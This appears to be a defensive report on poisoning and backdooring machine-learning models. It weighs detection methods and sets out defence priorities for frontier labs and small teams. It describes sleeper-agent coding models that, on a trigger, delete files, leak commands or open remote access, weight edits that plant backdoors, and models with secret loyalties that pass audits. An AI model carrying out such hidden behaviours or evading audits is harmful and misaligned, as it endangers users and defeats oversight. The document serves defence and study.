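In continual learning, a developer keeps updating a model with new data, as the owners of spam filters do. This lets an attacker spread the damage over many updates. Suppose each weekly update lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, and the developer compares each version with the previous one on a new test of 10,000 items. If the minimum detectable drop is 0.9 points, each comparison has about a 5% chance of showing a significant fall. An unpoisoned update would trigger the same alarm 2.5% of the time, so the developer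 could easily dismiss the alarms. After 30 weeks, the model would be 3 points less accurate. The developer could find the loss by comparing the model with a version saved at the start, but might blame it on changes in the world, such as new kinds of spam.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changes in the parameters to a central server. The server averages them:

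new model = old model + (1/n) · (sum of the n participants' changes)

Hospitals might use this method to share a model without sharing patient records. The organiser cannot inspect the training examples, and a central test set may not resemble every hospital's patients. If 100 hospitals have equal weight, one that follows the training procedure but uses poisoned data controls only 1% of the average. A hospital that also tampers with its update can multiply it by 100 to cancel the effect of averaging, unless the server limits the size of updates. Tampering with updates goes beyond data poisoning, but the same attacker could do both.

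Small fine-tuning projects take little effort to attack, and their tests are noisy. In the Greek fine-tuning experiment, changing only the random seed moved the score by 7.7 points, so a team that trained once could easily release a model without noticing that poison had made it 4 points worse. A dishonest contractor could cause such a loss, but it is often unclear what they would gain from making a client's model slightly worse. A hidden recommendation for a certain product could bring in money.

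Incomplete tests give attackers a similar opportunity. Deferred Poisoning is designed to make an image classifier fragile under noise, which a developer who tests only on clean pictures could miss. However, the attack needs far more control over the data than an outsider normally has.

### What real attackers have done

The claim that attackers prefer hidden changes is based mostly on reasoning about their incentives, and very little on observing them. Lukas and Kerschbaum say that a backdoor attacker has an incentive to preserve accuracy because the developer is then more likely to deploy the model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers will try to stay undetected because a defender who notices the poisoning may discard the training set. These inferences are sensible, but neither study includes a count of what real attackers chose.

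Industry surveys measure how worried defenders are, but they do not show whether the attackers they fear would want a backdoor, a narrow error or general damage. For example, when Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations for a study published in 2020, the organisations named data poisoning more often than any other attack as a threat to their business.

Spam filters provide some direct evidence. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts in a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. They wanted their own messages to get through, so this was an integrity attack under the 2010 scheme. Breaking the filter for everyone would have helped them less, because Google would have repaired it quickly. Their behavior fits the argument, but they were poisoning a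 system that learns continually from its users, which is very different from poisoning a language model's training corpus.

Zhang and colleagues provide the largest record of people who oppose AI. They searched 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026 and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed some action or tool. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning. They classified most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking, so this count understates poisoning in the broader sense. The count also includes posts that only discussed a tool. They also examined whole threads about nine tools and found 57 threads containing a claim that somebody had deployed one.

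Attackers who post in public forums are a biased sample. Activists want recruits and attention, so their campaigns for broad damage are public from the start. Someone planting a backdoor for profit has good reason to keep quiet, and a successful backdoor may never be discovered. General damage that a developer caught before release may also stay private, because the company has little to gain from announcing a failed run. Broad damage is a common aim among attackers who have declared themselves, but its share among the rest is unknown and can't be determined by counting known incidents.

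## What defenders should do first

High accuracy on held-out data is good evidence against broad damage but weak evidence against most hidden changes. Defenders can try to find or contain hidden changes by examining where the data came from, the data itself, the finished model's answers and weights, and the commands an agent tries to run. These checks differ greatly in how much effort they take and how well they have worked. It makes sense to start with those that take little effort and work against many attacks, then add those that depend on guessing what the attacker did.

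### Keep the accuracy test and guard it

Testing a model's accuracy takes very little computation compared with training it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and tests it on 100,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each, answers included. The test processes 100 million tokens, each requiring about a third of the computation needed to train on a token, so it uses about 0.0003% as much computation as the training run. It also finds ordinary faults, such as badly shuffled data, so it is worth running even if nobody attacks. If a developer dropped the test to save money, crude sabotage would become worthwhile for attackers again.

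The test is only useful if attackers cannot reach it, so the staff and software that collect training data should have no access to the questions. A separate group can write them, have trusted people check the answers, and store them on a system that logs every access. The group should also record a cryptographic hash of each test file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any character. Before each run, it should search the training data for its questions, including cached copies like the one that spoiled Marin's final training stage. Replacing a fifth of the questions every year would limit the damage from leaks and still leave enough old questions to compare new models with earlier ones.

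Holding out whole websites or contributors for the test is safer than splitting the data at random. Writing some of the test from scratch is also safer.

Slice tests extend the same method to narrower damage, but checking many slices produces false alarms. With 1,000 slices and the usual two-sided 5% significance level, about 25 would show a significant fall by chance. A stricter threshold can keep the risk of any false alarm to about 5%. If each slice has 100 questions and the clean model gets 95% of them right, the test can then reliably detect a fall of about 16 points on any one slice. That is enough to catch serious damage to one medical specialty or programming language, if the developer included a slice for it. Developers should choose slices based on what users do and what could hurt them most, because a public benchmark's categories may match neither.

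Robustness tests repeat some questions with spelling mistakes, rewording or long irrelevant passages, or add noise to pictures. They address attacks such as Deferred Poisoning, which are designed to leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

Once these tests are in place, adding more of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Making a test larger does not make it better at finding a backdoor if the test still lacks the trigger.

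### Records of where data came from

A provenance record lists each document's source, supplier, collection date and hash. With these records, a developer can refuse a source, notice that a file has changed, or find everything that a compromised contributor supplied. These steps work whatever the attacker wanted the model to do, so they are especially useful against hidden changes.

Hashes can also protect image collections from attackers who buy expired domains and replace the pictures hosted there. If the publisher of a collection records a hash for every picture, anyone who downloads the collection later can discard pictures that no longer match. But this check also discards pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized, so the developer loses some good data.

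A matching hash or a valid signature does not show that the content is safe. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes this point about signatures, lineage records and similar documents. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a worm called Miasma used hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 to release malicious versions of 32 software packages. The packages carried genuine supply-chain signatures because the attacker had taken over the system that issued them. Someone who stole a dataset publisher's credentials could do the same with poisoned data.

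A developer can record the addresses of most web pages but knows little about who wrote them. Controlling where data comes from is more practical for fine-tuning examples, human ratings and the data used late in training, because these collections are smaller and come from suppliers the developer can check. A developer could require two people to approve each new dataset and limit how much any one contractor supplies.

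Limiting each contractor's share of the examples does more against broad damage than against backdoors. In a set of 100,000 examples, a 1% limit would hold a dishonest contractor to 1,000, a third of the number usually poisoned in experiments on broad damage. But 50 to 90 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Knowing who wrote each example helps the developer more against backdoors, because it discourages contractors from cheating and helps an investigator afterwards.

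### Filtering and deduplication

A filter takes in documents and returns the ones that look acceptable. Its effect on the attacker's costs is simple to calculate. If a share p of the poison passes the filter, then

documents to submit = documents needed in training / p

A filter that removes 99% of the poison forces an attacker to submit 100 times as much. An attacker who needs 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor must then submit 25,000, which is still feasible with automated posting, but one who needs 10 billion tokens to cause broad damage must submit a trillion. The same filter can therefore stop the broad attack while only making the backdoor harder to plant.

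Filters also work best on poison that looks strange. Graf and colleagues found this when they had a language model rewrite web pages. The perplexity filter in the BenchDoor experiments missed nearly all the poison. Draganov and colleagues designed poison to survive training-data defences, including filters. Lukas and Kerschbaum noted in 2023 that stronger attacks had already broken defences that clean image datasets.

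Deduplication removes exact and near copies of a document, which defeats an attacker who posts one page thousands of times. An attacker can get around it by surrounding the trigger with different text on each page. A developer could also search for rare strings that appear on many unrelated websites, but somebody would have to review the results, which would include many innocent strings such as product codes.

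Developers need filters anyway to remove junk, so using them against poison takes little extra work. Better filtering should be a lower priority when a team decides what to add next, because it is unlikely to catch a few hundred well-written documents.

### Downloaded datasets and checkpoints

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), a report Microsoft published in November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can reach a coding agent through the training that follows pretraining and lead it to run an attacker's code. Three of its authors also worked on a paper from the same month that measured an attack of this kind.

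In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) played the part of someone who publishes a fine-tuned model for others to download. They started with two open models of 4 and 9 billion parameters and about 2,400 solved coding tasks. They added poisoned examples in which a trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file, and the agent responded with a harmful command. The commands deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user typed, or let the attacker connect to the machine. Matching examples without the trigger taught the models to behave normally when it was absent.

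The harmful command succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on code projects outside the training set when there were half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and in 33% to 63% when there were a quarter as many. An outsider could not add nearly that many poisoned examples to a web corpus, but a publisher could, because it controls the whole dataset.

The poisoning lowered the models' scores on ordinary coding tasks, so Syros and colleagues added a short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows the average scores, in per cent, before poisoning, after poisoning and after the extra training.

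| Model | Test | Original | Poisoned | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the extra training recovers most or all of the loss. That holds for the smaller model, but the larger one stayed 7 points below its original score on SWE-bench Verified. Their conclusion relies on a second set of averages, which leaves out attempts that ran out of time and puts the gap at only 1.3 points. Users whose agents keep running out of time would care about the 7-point gap.

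A team that downloads such a model can run the public original on the same tasks as a clean baseline, which a frontier developer usually lacks. A lower score would be a good reason not to use the download, but it would not prove poisoning. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about 5 points. That training barely changed the backdoor's success rate, so a team should not expect its own clean training to remove a backdoor.

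The backdoor can also depend on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. In one version, the harmful command appeared only if the harness was Claude Code and offered a particular scheduling tool. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. A team should therefore test a downloaded model with the exact harness, tools and settings it will use in practice.

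A program that reads the agent's reasoning might stop the attack's command in time, because the poisoned models wrote in their visible reasoning that they had noticed the trigger and would carry out the command. When Syros and colleagues removed those remarks from the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. But they also cite another attack in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks harmless.

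*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that malware scanners for model files, and safer file formats, prevent a file from running hidden code when somebody loads it. Neither checks what the model will do afterwards.

Clean training data does not guarantee a clean checkpoint. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears. The technique requires no retraining and is called Lazarus in Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual edits in the weights. An attacker who also fine-tuned the whole model would probably make those edits harder to find, because nearly every weight would have changed.

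### Searching a finished model for triggers

From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast and worked best on small models when the tester had other models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's contests.

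Reese and colleagues consider traditional trojan detection computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from innocent data, such as associating cows with grass. A search can therefore find a real trigger that no attacker planted.

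Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers without searching every possible input. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally begin a chat, which can make it reproduce pieces of its training data. It then picks out strings that stand out and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact string. Finally, it ranks the suspected triggers for a person to check.

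The scanner needs the model's weights but no training or knowledge of the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

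Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about 5% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 5% and a company scans 100 downloaded models, one of which has a backdoor. It would expect about five false alarms and 0.88 correct ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. The scan is still useful because a person can check whether a suggested trigger changes the model's behaviour.

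A trigger defined by meaning is harder to recover by sampling a model's outputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to respond with a quotation from Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. When they tried the Microsoft scanner's sampling step on it, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

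One detection method needs the suspect model's weights, a second model believed to be clean, and roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. The defender fine-tunes the clean model until its internal activations match the suspect model's on those prompts, then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks subjects by how much the activations differ. The harmless prompts do not activate the backdoor, so the clean model cannot learn it from them, and subjects related to the backdoor tend to rank highest.

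The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.74 and a backdoor triggered by a fixed string scored 0.34, on a scale where a perfect top-ten list scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.01. The prompts covered 518 subjects, including a few that Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately placed close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. A defender whose collection lacked the right subject would do worse. Someone also has to read the list and recognise what is odd.

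### Behavioural audits and interpretability

In a behavioural audit, the auditor asks the model questions and looks for suspicious answers, which can also reveal changes that have no trigger. The audit that Sun and colleagues designed for fine-tuned models doesn't require access to the weights, only the ability to query the fine-tuned model and its original and see the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. A small team could use it to check a model rented through an online service, if the service provides those probabilities. However, the audit rarely works unless the poisoned task is on the auditor's list of tasks.

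Passing a general-purpose audit is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because these audits have done poorly on conditional behaviour. Draganov and colleagues used Petri, a tool that automatically runs a model through many scenarios, on models with a planted political bias, including some that showed it only after a trigger. Petri's scores barely distinguished any of them from a clean model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that Petri and other methods failed to detect the loyalties of models that secretly favoured a particular party.

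Interpretability researchers study the computation inside the model instead of its answers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but many of these did not control the behaviour, and switching them off rarely prevented the change of language. An engineer who found such a feature could use it to detect the trigger, but might wrongly believe that disabling it had repaired the model.

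*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a useful way for defenders to detect a backdoor when they don't know its trigger. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity predicted when a test model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They worked even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. However, researchers had deliberately planted the backdoors in these models, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a backdoor planted by an attacker who expects such a check.

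Defenders who find a backdoor still have to remove it. Lukas and Kerschbaum could repair poisoned image classifiers with little loss of accuracy, but they needed 500 trusted pictures for CIFAR-10 (equal to 1% of the dataset) and more than 30,000 for ImageNet (2.5%). Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem for the wider range of models in TrojAI, because some of the backdoor may remain after a repair.

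### Defences with a proof

Some training methods put a mathematical limit on the effect of a given amount of poison. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites one such method, by Levine and Feizi (2021), among the defences applied during training. The developer uses a fixed rule to divide the training examples into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and decides each answer by a vote across the models. A poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

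If the winning answer gets v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, each corrupted model can narrow the gap by at most two votes, taking one from the winner and giving it to the runner-up. The winner therefore stays ahead if

number of poisoned examples < (v₁ − v₂)/2

Suppose 1,000 models vote, with 700 votes for the right answer and 100 for the next most common answer. Fewer than 300 poisoned documents could not change the result, whatever they contain, so an attack on this answer with 250 documents would fail.

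But each model then learns from very little data. Dividing 10 trillion tokens into 1,000 parts leaves 10 billion for each model, not much more than the 8 billion Ru and colleagues used to train their copies of GPT-2. The developer would be replacing a frontier model with 1,000 weak ones, which would have to vote on every token of an essay or program. Even on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for half the test images only if an attacker added no more than nine pictures. Their method was about 70% accurate, while a network trained normally on the same pictures can reach 95%.

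The method may suit a small classifier that makes one important decision, such as whether to block a file. It is impractical for training a general language model, and its guarantee does not cover an attacker with more documents than the limit.

### Limiting the harm when detection fails

A backdoored agent can do only what the system running it allows. Many harnesses run commands with all the user's permissions, including access to passwords and private files. A developer can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own copy of the project, and let it connect only to a short list of approved addresses.

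These limits would have weakened all three attacks that Syros and colleagues built. A backup outside the sandbox would restore the deleted files. An agent that could not change the user's settings could not install the program that leaks commands. Blocking unapproved connections would keep the attacker from reaching the machine. It would also stop the planted command in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, which had to download a script from the attacker's address. Defenders can apply these limits without knowing the trigger or suspecting the model, and the same limits protect against malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

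The list of approved connections has to cover every type of traffic, including DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes an agent that leaks data through DNS. A firewall that blocks ordinary web traffic but allows any DNS lookup would not stop the leak.

A sandbox does not protect against bad advice or a security hole that the agent writes into otherwise useful code. Another person should review the code, preferably with a scanner that does not rely on the same model. For medical answers, a program can check claims against a trusted database, as the New York University program did.

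Good data records help after somebody discovers an attack. If investigators learn the trigger, they can search the corpus for it, trace the documents to their sources and look for other material from the same places. The developer can then remove the poison and retrain. Records of when the model trained on each document also show which checkpoints are clean. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly through a run, the first appears on average after about 0.4% of the training, so the last clean checkpoint preserves almost none of the work unless the poison arrived late, for instance in a fine-tuning dataset.

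### How this order compares with official guidance

The most detailed government advice on training data is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued in May 2025. Its first recommendation is to use reliable sources and track where data came from, and it also recommends hashes, digital signatures and access controls. This is consistent with making control of sources a high priority. But the guidance is about protecting data, so a team that followed it perfectly could still download a backdoored checkpoint and let it run commands on an employee's computer.

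NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes targeted poisoning as very hard to defend against and suggests access controls, data cleaning, and records of the data's origin and integrity. For backdoors, it also suggests reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the finished model. It lists these defenses without prioritizing them for a team with a limited budget.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They also recommend careful data sourcing, checks on where models came from, filtering while the model runs and continuous monitoring. Their findings on large language models suggest that a small organisation should start with a sandbox rather than a testing team, which would need rare skills and could still miss the backdoor. A sandbox uses ordinary software and works whether or not anyone finds the trigger.

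### When broad damage deserves the money

Defenders should put hidden changes first only if somebody is already testing accuracy properly. Otherwise, they should guard against broad damage before buying a trigger scanner. This applies to, for example, a model that retrains every week on its users' data, a group of hospitals training a shared model, or a team working in a language with few good tests. In each case, a saboteur could easily cause a lasting decline in accuracy, and so could a careless mistake.

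The remedies are mostly cheap. A team that retrains its system every week should compare each new version with a fixed older one. The hospitals need test sets from each hospital, with answers checked by someone not involved in the training. A team that fine-tunes models should repeat the training with several seeds before it trusts a difference of a few points. A developer that already does all this would gain little from spending another million dollars on general benchmarks, and the same money could pay for a lot of sandboxing and source control.

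### Priorities for a frontier laboratory

1. Keep the accuracy tests private and in separate hands, with slices for high-risk subjects and a set of robustness tests. They cost a tiny fraction of a training run and protect against the crude attack as well as accidents.
2. Control who can add or change data after pretraining. A few dozen examples can plant a backdoor at this stage, and the datasets are small enough for people to inspect.
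3. Restrict what agents can do, both inside the laboratory and in the default settings of its products. This limits the damage from backdoors that every test missed.
4. Keep searchable records of the pretraining corpus. They seldom prevent an attack, but without them a laboratory that discovers one cannot find the source and may put the same poison into its next model.
5. Audit finished models for hidden behaviour, using several methods and people who did not train the model. The laboratory has the weights, earlier checkpoints and specialists that these methods need. The known failures are serious enough that a clean result should not justify looser permissions.
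6. Improve the filters against poison, beyond what data quality already requires. This raises the attacker's costs, but fluent poison in small amounts is likely to get through.
7. Fund research on proved limits and on interpretability. Neither can yet protect a frontier model, and few other organisations can afford to test them at that scale.

### Priorities for a small team that fine-tunes downloaded models

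1. Download the original model from its developer, check its hash and avoid fine-tuned versions from unknown publishers. The team cannot inspect someone else's training, so choosing a publisher is its best chance to keep a backdoor out.
2. Run any agent in a sandbox with few permissions and no passwords that it does not need. If the model only answers questions, the team can skip this and spend the time on testing.
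3. Write a private test from the team's own work and run it on the original and the fine-tuned model, in the same harness that the team will use. A few hundred questions will reveal a large loss of accuracy, and repeated training runs will show how much of a smaller one is chance.
4. Read the fine-tuning data. At a minute each, 1,000 examples take about 17 hours, which is affordable for a team and impossible for a web corpus. Readers should look for repeated names, products and odd phrases, though they may not recognise poison that looks like ordinary text.
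5. Run a trigger scanner or a comparison with the original model if one is available. This takes little work, but a pass does not make an unknown publisher trustworthy.
6. Keep the original model, the data and the training settings. If something goes wrong, the team can remove the suspect examples and train again, or switch to another model.
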